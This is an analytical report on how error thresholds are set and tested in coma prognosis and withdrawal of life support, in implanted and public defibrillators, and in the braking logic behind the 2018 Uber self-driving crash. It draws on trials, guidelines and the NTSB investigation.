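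European data also show withdrawals on limited evidence. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* reports that, in a German cohort, doctors limited treatment early in about a third of the patients whose prognosis was still unclear. *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome* (Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covers 497 patients from two large international trials. Doctors had withdrawn treatment from these patients after the recommended 72 hours, at least partly for neurological reasons, but only 303 of them had two or more of the bad signs that European guidelines require to predict a poor outcome.

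Not all of the others were mistakes. Some patients have said in advance that they would refuse prolonged intensive care, and others have illnesses that would make recovery short or painful. A family that knows this may reasonably choose withdrawal when the chance of waking is 5%. Still, these records show that many withdrawals take place without evidence that could support a 0.1% error rate.

### The source of a 5% limit

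Developers of prediction software also need a limit on error. *Predicting Neurological Recovery from Coma After Cardiac Arrest*, by Reyna, Amorim and colleagues, describes the 2023 round of the George B. Moody PhysioNet Challenge, an annual competition in analysing medical data. The data came from 1,020 patients at seven hospitals in the United States, the Netherlands and Belgium, with more than 57,000 hours of recordings. Each of the 111 teams submitted software to estimate each patient's probability of a poor outcome. The winner was the team that identified the most patients with poor outcomes while keeping the false positive rate at each hospital to 5% or less.

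The organisers restricted this error because, they wrote, withdrawing treatment from someone who could recover is much more serious than prolonging the care of someone who will not. They attributed the 5% figure to professional societies, but neither of the two works they cite comes from a society that deals with cardiac arrest. One is a guide to avoiding false-positive findings in biological research, and the other is about false-positive COVID-19 tests in an area where few people had the disease.

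Some medical societies use figures of about this size. The guidelines by Rajajee and colleagues, written for the Neurocritical Care Society and its German counterpart, call a sign "reliable" only if most of the eligible studies found a false positive rate of 3% or less, with the upper end of the 95% confidence interval at 10% or less. For a "moderately reliable" sign, the rate may be up to 5%, with no limit on the confidence interval. Only two signs qualified as reliable: pupils that do not react to light after 72 hours, and no normal response to nerve stimulation on either side of the brain.

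In Europe, the current guidance is *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine guidelines 2025* (2025). Resuscitation Council UK bases its guidance on that document and gives no figure for acceptable error. It advises only that "a high specificity and precision are desirable" when predicting a poor outcome, where specificity is one minus the false positive rate. It considers a poor outcome likely if a patient is still unconscious after 72 hours, has at least two of six listed signs, and doctors have ruled out other explanations, such as sedation. Benghanem and colleagues, citing the European guidelines, define a highly specific sign as one with a false positive rate below 5%.

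The competition's limit therefore has some professional support, though not in the works the organisers cited, and it matches the looser of the American and German standards. But those standards apply to single signs, which doctors are supposed to combine. If two signs each had a false positive rate of 3% and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong for only about 0.09% of patients capable of recovery. That would satisfy the majority in the survey by Steinberg and colleagues. However, the errors may well be related, because intensive care drugs can both disturb a patient's EEG and make the pupils hard to assess. The competition instead applied its limit to the software's overall prediction, and that limit of 5% is 50 times the error rate most respondents would accept for withdrawing life support.

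### What the competition tested

The winning team, AIRhythm, scored 0.792, meaning its software identified 79% of the patients with poor outcomes while staying within the 5% limit. The next two teams, ComaToss and TUD EEG, scored 0.787 and 0.718. The same three entries scored between 0.958 and 1.000 on the data the teams had used to build them. The organisers had kept back 30% of the patients for the final test, including every patient from one of the hospitals.

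The final test was still easier than real use because the scoring program chose the cut-off using the test patients' outcomes, while a doctor has to choose it before knowing what will happen to the patient. For each hospital, the program found the cut-off that kept the false positive rate within 5%, then counted how many poor outcomes the software had identified at that cut-off. The scores therefore measure how well the software ranked patients, but they don't show that any cut-off chosen in advance would have kept the false positive rate within 5%. Even the hospital that was new to the software had a cut-off fitted to its own results, which a hospital installing the product would not have.

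Small samples make this worse. The final test included about 306 patients, an average of 44 per hospital, and only those who recovered could be false positives. At a hospital with 19 such patients, one error would give a false positive rate of 5.3%, so the rule allowed none. Even so, a cut-off that produces no errors among 19 patients could easily have an actual false positive rate of 10%.

The dataset of 1,020 patients was too small to establish a 0.1% rate under any scoring system. By the 3/n rule, that would take about 3,000 patients who recovered, with no false predictions among them. In the Pittsburgh registry, 620 of 2,391 patients had good outcomes over about twelve and a half years. At that pace, a single hospital would need about 60 years to collect 3,000 such patients.

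Established tests have the same problem. Benghanem and colleagues list a false positive rate of 0%, with a confidence interval of 0% to 23.1%, for an EEG that shows almost no background activity but has regular bursts of abnormal discharges. If a doctor tells a family that this sign has never been wrong, the statement may be true but based on very few patients.

Specialists seem open to using such software, within limits. Coelho, O'Phelan and colleagues (2026), in *Providers' Perceptions of AI Integration in Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, surveyed 38 clinicians who treat critically ill patients with brain injuries. About two-thirds thought AI tools could help in discussions about withdrawal, but 87% worried about relying on them too much, and respondents stressed that the tools should support the decision, not determine it. The survey was small, and 39% of respondents were still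 residents. The same percentage expected AI to support less experienced clinicians, who may be the least able to recognise when its prediction is wrong.

### Patients who died after withdrawal

Elmer and colleagues tried to estimate how many patients might have lived. Of the 2,391 comatose patients in the Pittsburgh registry, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital, 340 had clearly poor outcomes, such as brain death, and 1,431 died with their potential for recovery unknown. The article describes all 1,431 as dying after doctors limited or withdrew life support, but 564 of them died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The researchers included those 564 because doctors may have withheld some treatments from them.

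Thirty-eight international experts, working in groups of three or four, then reviewed the records of the 1,431 patients. They looked at the original scans and EEGs, asked questions, and separately estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive if treatment had continued. The main analysis used a cut-off of 1%, based on the survey by Steinberg and colleagues. For 913 patients, or 64%, at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more. The table shows how the result changes with the cut-off and with the amount of agreement required.

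| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 (64%) | 227 (16%) |
| 5% or more | 443 (31%) | 70 (5%) |
| 10% or more | 203 (14%) | 18 (1%) |

If each of the 913 patients had exactly a 1% chance of recovery, about nine would have recovered. The count of 913 depends on the most hopeful expert in each group, and the median estimate across all reviews was below 1%. On the other hand, the experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic, and those who worked at the treating hospital gave lower estimates than outsiders.

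Nobody can check the estimates against what would have happened. When the researchers mixed in 30 patients who had in fact recovered, the experts' median estimate of their chance of recovery was above 50%. But those were probably easier cases, and success with them is weak evidence that an expert can distinguish a 0.5% chance from a 2% one. The disagreement between experts is more informative than their estimates. In 48% of cases, experts looking at the same evidence put the chance of recovery on different sides of 1%. A hospital that adopted a 1% threshold could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same patient, depending on who was on duty.

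### The self-fulfilling prophecy

Errors in prognosis after cardiac arrest are especially hard to detect. Suppose 100 patients show a certain sign, and ten of them would wake if treatment continued. Their doctors believe the sign is always fatal, so they withdraw treatment and all 100 die. Because every recorded patient with the sign died, the next doctor trusts it even more, and software trained on the records learns to predict death from it. Researchers call this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

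The problem affects the PhysioNet data too. The organisers counted every death as a poor outcome, whether the patient died of brain damage or because doctors had withdrawn treatment. If those doctors were too pessimistic about some patients, software that made the same error would have scored higher. Reyna and colleagues mention the concern but could not tell which patients it applied to.

Changing how researchers count patients whose potential for recovery is uncertain doesn't solve the problem. In the Pittsburgh registry, 26% of patients had good outcomes. If everyone in the uncertain group could have recovered, the figure would have been 86%. The true figure lies between the two, but that range is too wide to be useful for setting a threshold.

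Better evidence comes from patients whose treatment continued despite bad signs. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* describes a hospital that followed such patients after discharging them in a coma or without awareness, and found no unexpected late recoveries. This is reassuring about the hospital's own rules, which usually required at least seven days of observation, but it is little evidence about hospitals that decide sooner.

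Lagebrant and colleagues made a similar comparison between the 497 patients from the two trials and patients in South Korea and some Italian communities, where doctors rarely withdraw life support. They matched patients who had the same number of bad signs and were similar in features such as age and the time before circulation returned. Among patients with two or more bad signs, none of the 133 matched Koreans or 69 matched Italians had a good outcome six months later, even though their treatment had continued. Between 15% and 25% survived, all with severe disability.

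This is the strongest evidence that the European two-sign rule does not merely cause the deaths it predicts. Across the full Korean and Italian groups, none of the 418 patients with good outcomes had shown two of the signs, which puts the rule's false positive rate below about 0.7% at 95% confidence. This estimate is rough because many patients had undergone only two or three of the tests and might have shown more signs if doctors had done the others. So even the best-supported rule has not been shown to meet the 0.1% limit that most respondents wanted.

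When the comparison also included patients with fewer bad signs, however, only one of the 298 trial patients matched with Koreans had a good outcome, compared with 55 of the Koreans (18%). None of the 166 matched with Italians did, compared with 43 of the Italians (26%). The article's summary gives 18% to 26% as the rate for patients with an unclear prognosis, but those percentages cover all the matched patients. Nobody with two or more signs recovered well, so the rate among those with fewer works out at about 37% for the Koreans and 46% for the Italians.

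Lagebrant and colleagues estimated that 17% or 18% of the 497 patients would have had a good outcome if doctors had not withdrawn treatment. The estimate is probably too high, but if correct, it is an error rate far above any the surveyed doctors said they would accept. Half of the withdrawals happened more than 143 hours after the cardiac arrest, and the matching did not account for how long patients had been unconscious. Some of the Korean and Italian patients may have woken before then, so they would have had better prospects than the patients they were matched with. The doctors in the trials may also have known of problems that the data did not record.

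The researchers also matched all the eligible patients, whether or not anyone had withdrawn treatment, and found that 31% to 32% had a good outcome in both groups. If withdrawal had prevented a good recovery in 88 of the 2,768 eligible trial patients, as the higher estimate implies, the trial group should have done about three percentage points worse. Differences in care between countries could hide a gap of that size, so the comparison does not support the higher estimate but does not rule it out.

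Data from these countries are also limited because a pessimistic prediction can contribute to a death even where withdrawal is rare. Rajajee and colleagues point out that doctors who do not withdraw treatment may still decide against adding more, for example by not attempting resuscitation after a second cardiac arrest. Still, Benghanem and colleagues report that prognostic tests perform about as well in such countries as elsewhere, which suggests that self-fulfilling predictions do not account for most of the tests' apparent accuracy.

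Late recoveries are the clearest reason for caution with patients whose signs are mixed. In a study from Taiwan, where the law restricts withdrawal, 7% of cardiac arrest survivors woke more than a week after resuscitation, and 74% of them had excellent function six months later. For a patient with fewer than two bad signs, the European guidelines recommend continued observation and retesting, but they do not specify how long to wait or how small a chance of recovery would justify withdrawing life support. Doctors and families have to set that threshold themselves, often without stating a number.

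## Trials and published standards for defibrillator thresholds

When doctors withdraw life support, nobody finds out whether the patient would have recovered. Defibrillator research avoids that problem because investigators have randomly assigned patients to different thresholds and counted the deaths in each group. Defibrillators are much simpler than modern AI, but they also classify data and act on the result, and an implanted one gives a shock without human approval.

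### How an implanted defibrillator decides

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) usually sits under the skin and monitors the heart through a wire. It treats two rhythms that start in the heart's lower chambers, the ventricles. Ventricular fibrillation (VF) kills within minutes unless the patient receives a shock. Ventricular tachycardia (VT) is a fast, usually regular rhythm that may stop on its own or turn into VF. For VT, the device can first try pacing, a burst of weak electrical pulses that often restores a normal rhythm without a shock.

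The device measures the time between heartbeats and compares it with a rate cut-off. At a cut-off of 200 beats a minute, for example, it counts only intervals shorter than 300 milliseconds. The fast rhythm must also last for a minimum time, which doctors set in seconds or as a count, such as 30 of the last 40 intervals. Rhythm discriminators check for fast rhythms that start in the upper chambers and rarely kill. They test whether the heart sped up suddenly, the beats are regular and the electrical signal has its normal shape.

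Heart rate is therefore the score, and a higher cut-off or a longer wait makes the threshold stricter. A low cut-off and a short wait seem best because a needless shock is painful but a missed VF is fatal, and doctors had generally favoured quick treatment.

### The MADIT-RIT trial

Arthur Moss and colleagues tested that choice in MADIT-RIT, whose results they published in 2012. In an earlier trial, 11.5% of the patients had received at least one shock they did not need, according to *AHA: Patients benefit with changes in ICD programming* in Cardiovascular Business. For MADIT-RIT, the investigators enrolled 1,500 patients with heart disease but no history of VT or VF at 98 hospitals in North America, Europe, Israel and Japan. Boston Scientific made the devices and funded the trial.

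The investigators randomly assigned patients to one of three settings and followed them for an average of 1.4 years. The table combines the settings with results from the American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy*. "Inappropriate" treatment means pacing or a shock for a rhythm that did not come from the ventricles.

| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
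|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 514 | 500 | 486 |
| Wait at 170–199 beats a minute | 2.5 s | no treatment | 60 s |
| Wait at 200–249 | 1 s | 2.5 s | 12 s |
| Wait at 250 or more | 1 s | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Any inappropriate treatment | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Inappropriate shock | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Any appropriate treatment | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Appropriate shock | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| Deaths | 34 (6.6%) | 16 (3.2%) | 21 (4.3%) |

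A hazard ratio compares how quickly events occur in two groups. Relative to conventional settings, the hazard ratio for a first inappropriate treatment was 0.21 with the high-rate setting and 0.24 with the delayed one, so both cut the rate by more than three-quarters.

Appropriate treatment also became rarer, as expected with a stricter threshold, but almost all of the drop was in pacing. The share of patients who received an appropriate shock barely changed. Waiting even a minute let some episodes of VT stop on their own, and Moss and colleagues concluded that many episodes would have stopped without treatment. If so, the conventional devices had often identified the rhythm correctly but treated it unnecessarily.

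Fewer patients died with the stricter settings, and fainting was about equally common in all three groups, although the investigators had worried that a higher cut-off or a longer wait might cause "modest increases in mortality and syncope" (fainting). The hazard ratio for death was 0.45 with the high-rate setting (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.85) and 0.56 with the delayed setting (0.30 to 1.02), though the reduction was not statistically significant for the delayed setting.

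The size of the benefit is uncertain. Only 71 patients died in the trial, and the confidence interval for the high-rate setting runs from a 15% to a 76% reduction in deaths. Deaths were also a secondary outcome. Moss and colleagues suggested that patients lived longer because inappropriate shocks had damaged fewer hearts, but the share of patients who had such a shock fell only from 4% to 2%, which could be chance. The American College of Cardiology suggested that unnecessary pacing may do harm too, and called the results "hypothesis generating". In contrast, *Contemporary adherence to therapy restrictive implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming*, by Saleh, Arnold and colleagues, treats it as settled by several large trials that restricting treatment saves lives.

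MADIT-RIT gives firmer evidence that the stricter settings did not cause a large increase in deaths, since the upper ends of the two intervals are 0.85 and 1.02. That evidence covers errors nobody noticed. If an ICD missed VF in a patient who died alone at home, the death counted against that patient's setting whatever the doctor wrote on the certificate. The investigators also didn't have to decide how to weigh wrongful treatment against missed treatment when comparing the settings, because deaths from both went into the same total.

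In an editorial published with the trial, Bruce Wilkoff of the Cleveland Clinic advised doctors to wait for certainty before treating. He acknowledged that this would lead to "systematic underdetection of some important arrhythmias" but expected better survival overall.

### Devices that failed to treat

*Failure to Treat Life-Threatening Ventricular Tachyarrhythmias in Contemporary Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillators* (Thøgersen, Larsen and colleagues, 2017) describes ten cases from four institutions in which a normally functioning ICD gave no timely shock for ventricular fibrillation (VF). Five patients died of untreated VF, four needed a shock from an external defibrillator, and a delayed shock from the ICD saved one.

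In nine of the ten cases, the rhythm never met the programmed criteria for a shock, or stopped meeting them before the device could deliver one. In seven of those nine, the rate cut-off was within the range of 185 to 200 beats a minute that a 2015 expert consensus recommended for all makers, but no published trial had tested that cut-off on devices from the same maker. MADIT-RIT had tested a cut-off of 200 on Boston Scientific devices. Trials of Medtronic devices had used 182 to 188, and a trial of St. Jude devices had used 180.

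The same cut-off can work differently in another maker's device because the other settings differ. A 66-year-old man had a St. Jude device with a cut-off of 190. It detected his VF and charged, but it missed several weak signals, classified the resulting gaps as slow beats and cancelled the shock. Thøgersen and colleagues worked out that the device would have delivered the shock at a cut-off of 180. Paramedics restarted his heart, but he died of brain damage.

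In another case, a discriminator in a 75-year-old man's Biotronik device required the heart to speed up suddenly by 20% before classifying a rhythm as VT. The measured change was 19%, so the device withheld treatment. When the rhythm became VF, the device missed some beats, which made the rhythm look irregular, and another discriminator classified it as harmless. The man died after a long attempt at resuscitation, although his settings matched those the consensus listed as preferred for his device.

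Doctors had tested eight of the ten devices when implanting them, and all eight had detected VF reliably at the settings that later failed. VF varies even within one patient, so a setting needs a margin of safety that one successful test can't demonstrate.

These ten cases show how the settings can fail. Because the patients were chosen for their device failures, the cases cannot be used to estimate how often such failures happen or how many other patients the same settings protected. At the two institutions that tracked every death, such failures accounted for five of 47 deaths among ICD patients. Thøgersen and colleagues also note that the trials reported no deaths from untreated VF among 6,414 patients with stricter settings. By the 3/n rule, the upper limit on the rate is about 1 in 2,100 over the length of those trials, assuming any such death would have been recognised.

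*2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement* (Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues, 2019) made a similar point about visibility. A patient spared a needless shock never knows it, while doctors record a fatal failure in detail. The update concluded that trials and large registries should guide settings more than individual cases. That is a good reason not to abandon strict settings, but it does not answer Thøgersen and colleagues, who also want doctors to follow the trials but object to applying results from one maker's devices to another's.

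Doctors also don't record most fatal failures in detail. *When ICDs Do Not Deliver*, a review from Barts Heart Centre in London, reports that staff rarely read an ICD's memory after a patient dies. In one trial of 1,820 patients, researchers read the devices of 24 who had died suddenly and found an unsatisfactory response in six. The overall risk was small, but the device had not done its job in a quarter of the sudden deaths they examined. UCSF (2015) describes an autopsy study that found the same pattern. Of eight people who died suddenly with an ICD, five had devices that failed to sense VF, and a sixth had a device that missed VT because of its programming.

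In 2020, staff at Barts checked 849 patients with the hospital's version of the strict settings, followed for an average of 20 months, and found no undetected dangerous rhythms. Reassured, they kept using those settings in a clinic with more than 4,000 ICD patients. They later learned that six patients had died without the shocks they needed, and they learned this only because remote monitors happened to send data after the deaths. Finding no failures in 849 patients rules out only failure rates above about 0.35%, so there could still be up to about 14 failures among 4,000 patients.

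The same gap affects the published accuracy of discriminators, because researchers mostly test them on episodes that patients survived. One study of a Medtronic discriminator reported a sensitivity of 98.6%. Another, which used extra data from the heart's upper chambers to identify true VT, reported 90%.

Makers can also improve detection instead of moving the cut-off. Abbott, which now owns St. Jude, has added a feature that checks for VF when the signals are weak. *A Case of VF Misclassification Corrected by VF Therapy Assurance* (Matsumoto, Shimeno and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient whose first shock failed. Using this feature, the device detected that VF was continuing and delivered another shock. The patient survived, but one case cannot show how often the feature helps or how often it causes needless shocks.

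### Who chooses an implanted device's settings

Every ICD leaves the factory with default settings, which manufacturers call nominal. A committee of 35 experts wrote the Heart Rhythm Society's *2015 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/SOLAECE Expert Consensus Statement* (2015), and on average 96% of them approved each of its 32 recommendations. Stiles and colleagues' 2019 update, which Wilkoff co-wrote, translates the recommendations into a table for each manufacturer and marks every value that differs from the factory setting. The physician then programs the device.

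The next table compares the cut-offs tested in trials with the lowest cut-off at which the 2019 update recommends treatment for patients with no history of VT.

| Maker | Recommended cut-off | Already the factory setting? | Tested in trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medtronic | 188 | Yes | 182–188 |
| Abbott (St. Jude) | 187 | No | 180 |
| Biotronik | 188 | No | No published trial |
| Boston Scientific | 185 with a 12 s wait, or 200 with 2.5 s | No | 200 with 2.5 s, or 170 with 60 s |

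A doctor who keeps the default settings will therefore follow the recommendation with a Medtronic device but not with the others. Seven years after MADIT-RIT, the company that had paid for the trial still had not made the setting with the fewest deaths its default. The recommended cut-off for Abbott devices was still higher than the tested one.

No organisation takes full responsibility for these numbers. Four professional societies, whose initials are in the update's title, endorsed it. Yet a notice above each table states that the values are the recommendations "of the writing committee only" and do not represent the societies' position. It adds that the values are not necessarily what the manufacturer would recommend, nor exactly what the trials tested, and that each physician must decide whether they suit the patient. Stiles and colleagues want doctors to make that decision with patients.

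In practice, many physicians have not adopted the stricter settings. Saleh and colleagues examined 1,815 ICDs that European patients received between 2018 and 2022, and 68.7% did not meet the trial-based standard. About a third allowed treatment at 180 beats a minute or less. Of the ICDs from makers whose devices count a share of recent beats, such as 30 out of 40, 48% did not meet the standard, which implies that about 83% of the other ICDs didn't either. Factory settings may explain part of that difference, though the researchers did not report testing this.

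Most of the devices that missed the standard were therefore at risk of treating too readily, the error that MADIT-RIT measured. Thøgersen and colleagues' patients died because their devices did not treat readily enough. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* notes that ICDs implanted before the trials probably still have less strict settings unless someone has changed them. When one hospital reprogrammed new and old devices to a common protocol, inappropriate treatment fell compared with earlier patients, and deaths and fainting stayed about the same.

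### The 1997 goals for public defibrillators

A bystander using an automated external defibrillator (AED) in an airport or office sticks two pads on the chest of someone who has collapsed, and the software decides whether to advise or deliver a shock. Nobody can adjust the threshold for each patient, so the designers must choose one for everyone.

In 1993, the American Heart Association appointed a task force on these devices. Its conference the following year drew more than 300 people from science, industry, health care, law and the federal government, as the American Heart Association's *Public Access Defibrillation* (reposted in 2016) recounts. That list does not mention patients. In 1997, the task force published the minimum share of correct decisions that the software should reach for each type of rhythm. Philips reproduces these goals in the manual for one of its AEDs:

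| Rhythm | Correct decision | Minimum share correct | Lower confidence limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse VF (large waves) | Shock | over 90% | 87% |
| Rapid VT | Shock | over 75% | 67% |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | over 99% | 97% |
| Asystole (no electrical activity) | No shock | over 95% | 92% |
| Other non-shockable rhythms | No shock | over 95% | 88% |

The limits on wrongful shocks are stricter than those on missed ones, even though a person in VF will die without a shock. *Deep Feature Learning for Sudden Cardiac Arrest Detection in Automated External Defibrillators* explains that a wrongful shock may cause a cardiac arrest. *Fully Convolutional Deep Neural Networks with Optimized Hyperparameters* adds that a shock cannot help a patient in a non-shockable rhythm and may make the rhythm worse. The danger is greatest for someone who has only fainted and whose heart is beating normally,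 which fits the 99% goal for that group. The device may also be able to correct a missed shock, since it analyses the rhythm again after a few minutes of chest compressions. These reasons support strict limits on wrongful shocks but do not explain why the goal for VF is 90% instead of, say, 95%.

Even when a device meets the goals, a sizeable share of its shocks can be mistakes, because VF or VT is the first rhythm in only 10% to 30% of cardiac arrests outside hospital. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have VF and the other 800 have rhythms with a 95% goal. A device that only just met the goals would miss 20 of the patients with VF and wrongly shock 40 of the others, so almost one in five of its shocks would be a mistake.

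The goals also set no minimum for rhythms between shockable and non-shockable, such as fine VF, in which the waves are small. Manufacturers only have to report what their software does with these rhythms. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* reports that the AEDs studied advised a shock in 75% of fine VF cases. The software's designers had to decide how to treat these patients without a published goal.

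### How regulators and manufacturers use the goals

Regulators and standards bodies adopted the task force's recommended figures. Innolitics' *Philips HeartStart FR3 Defibrillator*, a record of the US Food and Drug Administration's approval of that AED, lists them as the acceptance criteria. The device detected 98.7% of coarse VF but only 78% of VT, just above the 75% minimum. DF80, an American technical standard for defibrillators, contains matching requirements, and manufacturers cite both it and the task force's recommendations in their manuals. Anyone who buys an AED can therefore look up its error rates for each type of rhythm, which is unusual for medical software.

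Small samples limit what can be concluded from those tables. In tests on children's heart rhythms, ZOLL, another manufacturer, found no errors in 208 recordings of normal rhythm. The lower confidence limit was 98.6%, so the result did not establish that the device met the 99% goal. Some children also contributed more than one recording, which makes the sample less informative than its size suggests.

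The test recordings are also cleaner than real emergencies, since each must contain a single rhythm and no interference, according to *Machine Learning Techniques for the Detection of Shockable Rhythms*. A review of three years of AED use by Boston's emergency services, summarised in AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals*, found that the devices identified 81.0% of VF and VT and correctly withheld a shock in 99.9% of other cases. Applied to the 1,000 patients above, those rates would mean 38 missed shocks and about one wrongful shock. Operators caused slightly more than half of the errors in the review. Many errors happened because someone moved the patient during the analysis, which changing the threshold would not fix.

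### Machine-learning classifiers and the same goals

Researchers judge new rhythm classifiers by the 1997 performance goals. *A review of progress and an advanced method for shock advice algorithms* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Le, 2022) reports that older methods based on hand-set thresholds fell short of these goals and that machine learning has greatly improved performance. Manufacturers report that their algorithms meet the goals, but they often test them on their own recordings, which makes their results hard to compare with those of researchers.

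Many researchers now want AEDs to analyse the rhythm while a rescuer is still pressing on the chest, because each pause in compressions interrupts the blood supply to the brain. But compressions distort the signal. *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal*, published in 2026, measured the effect on a commercial algorithm. The algorithm detected every case of VF on clean recordings, but only 72% when there was interference from compressions. After a neural network filtered out the interference, it detected 94%, which is above the goal. But on the filtered recordings it correctly withheld a shock in 98.82% of normal rhythms, just below the required 99%.

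The AEDs in the clinical study combined an analysis during chest compressions with a five-second analysis after compressions stopped. During compressions, they correctly withheld a shock in 86.5% of asystole cases, below the 95% goal. Overall, they advised a shock in 94.9% of shockable cases and withheld one in at least 99.3% of non-shockable cases.

A fixed goal protects patients from a manufacturer that might prefer a looser one, but it does not account for the time a device takes to reach its decision. The filtered algorithm would give about two more wrongful shocks per 1,000 normal rhythms than the goal allows. If skipping the pause prevented more deaths than those extra shocks caused, the filtered algorithm would be the better one to use, even though it failed the goal. The 1997 figures cannot show whether it would, but a randomised trial that counted deaths, as MADIT-RIT did, might.

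## The Uber crash investigation and automatic braking

The self-driving test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 had no published accuracy goals to meet, unlike public defibrillators. Its developer, Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, decided for itself when the car would brake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate, later reconstructed those decisions from the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the fullest public record of how timers and limits can act as an implicit threshold.

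### The last six seconds

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself with one operator on board. It detected her with radar and with lidar, which measures distance using laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software interpreted her |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | A vehicle, not in the car's path |
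| 5.2 | 44.6 | An unknown object, standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 44.8 to 44.7 | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object, either still or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | A bicycle, standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | A bicycle moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | An unknown object partly in the car's lane, which the car could steer around |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | A bicycle in the car's path: an emergency, so the software suppresses braking |
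| 0.2 | 40.5 | Still in the path: suppression ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes the wheel |

The car slowed a little in the last seconds only because its route included a right turn ahead.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it also stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. She was walking steadily towards the car's lane, but without those positions the software treated her as standing still or following the traffic. Wald's sequential test instead adds each new observation to the evidence already collected.

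Uber could have foreseen that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they met people crossing this way, and operator training covered such encounters. Yet the software did not treat crossing the road away from a crosswalk as a likely goal for a pedestrian.

### The limits on braking

Once the software recognised the emergency, four design choices determined what the car did:

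- An emergency meant that preventing a collision would take a deceleration of more than 7 m/s² (0.71 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity) or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³.
- In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over.
- After that second, it could brake at no more than 7 m/s². Police found that the car could average 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road.
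- It would brake that hard only if doing so would prevent the collision. If a collision was unavoidable within the limits, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even though hard braking would have softened the impact.

Together, the limits made the car's response weakest when the danger was greatest, though each looks moderate on its own. The car could brake immediately for a hazard that required 6 m/s² of deceleration, but it waited a second if the hazard required 8 m/s². After that wait, a real hazard still in the way would require even harder braking, which the cap ruled out. The car would therefore brake hard in an emergency only if the hazard had partly cleared during the wait.

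Choosing not to soften a crash also implies a judgement that hitting someone at 15 mph is no better than hitting them at 40.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

### What earlier or harder braking could have done

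The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much each limit mattered. If v is the car's speed, δ the delay before the brakes take hold and a the deceleration, then

stopping distance = vδ + v²/(2a)

When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had continued at that speed for a brake delay of 0.2 seconds and then braked steadily at 0.92 g, it would have needed nearly 25 metres to stop, with 3.9 metres covered during the delay and 20.7 metres while braking.

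| Start of braking, in seconds before impact | Distance left | Result at 0.92 g | Result at 7 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 50 m | Stops | Stops |
| 1.5 | 28 m | Stops | Hits at 15 mph |
| 1.2 | 22 m | Hits at 14 mph | Hits at 24 mph |
| 0.2 | 4 m | No time to slow down | No time to slow down |

An impact at 14 mph has less than a seventh of the energy of one at 39 mph. The braking car would also have arrived about 0.4 seconds later, giving Herzberg time to walk another half a metre, so it might have missed her. The result depends heavily on the assumed delay. If the brakes had taken effect in less than a tenth of a second, the car could have stopped just before reaching her. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, it would have hit her at almost 20 mph.

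The last column makes Uber's system look better than it was, because it assumes the brakes reach full strength at once. Deceleration could increase at no more than 5 m/s³, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than it had left. Even if it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 34 to 38 mph, depending on how much the slowdown for the turn contributed.

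Removing the one-second delay alone would therefore have achieved little. With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the car could not have prevented the collision within its other limits, so it would only have sounded the alarm and begun its gentle slowdown a second earlier. Better prediction would have helped far more. If the software had recognised the danger 2.6 seconds before impact, the car could have stopped a few metres short without exceeding any of its limits, and the situation would not have counted as an emergency.

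The NTSB analysed whether an attentive driver could have stopped the car in time. It calculated that the car would take 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph at 0.92 g. It concluded that a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 3.5 seconds of the first radar detection, or within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend before the crash site. Both deadlines fall about two seconds before impact. The board seems to have set them by subtracting the stopping time from the time to impact. That is stricter than necessary, because a car braking steadily to a halt covers only half the distance it would cover at constant speed. Based on stopping distance, the car could still have stopped if full braking had begun about 1.3 seconds before impact. This later deadline strengthens the board's conclusion that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash, and means the software recognised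 the emergency only about a tenth of a second too late.

Volvo simulated how its own system would have responded to 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The system started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. It avoided her in 17 versions, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, reproduced the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

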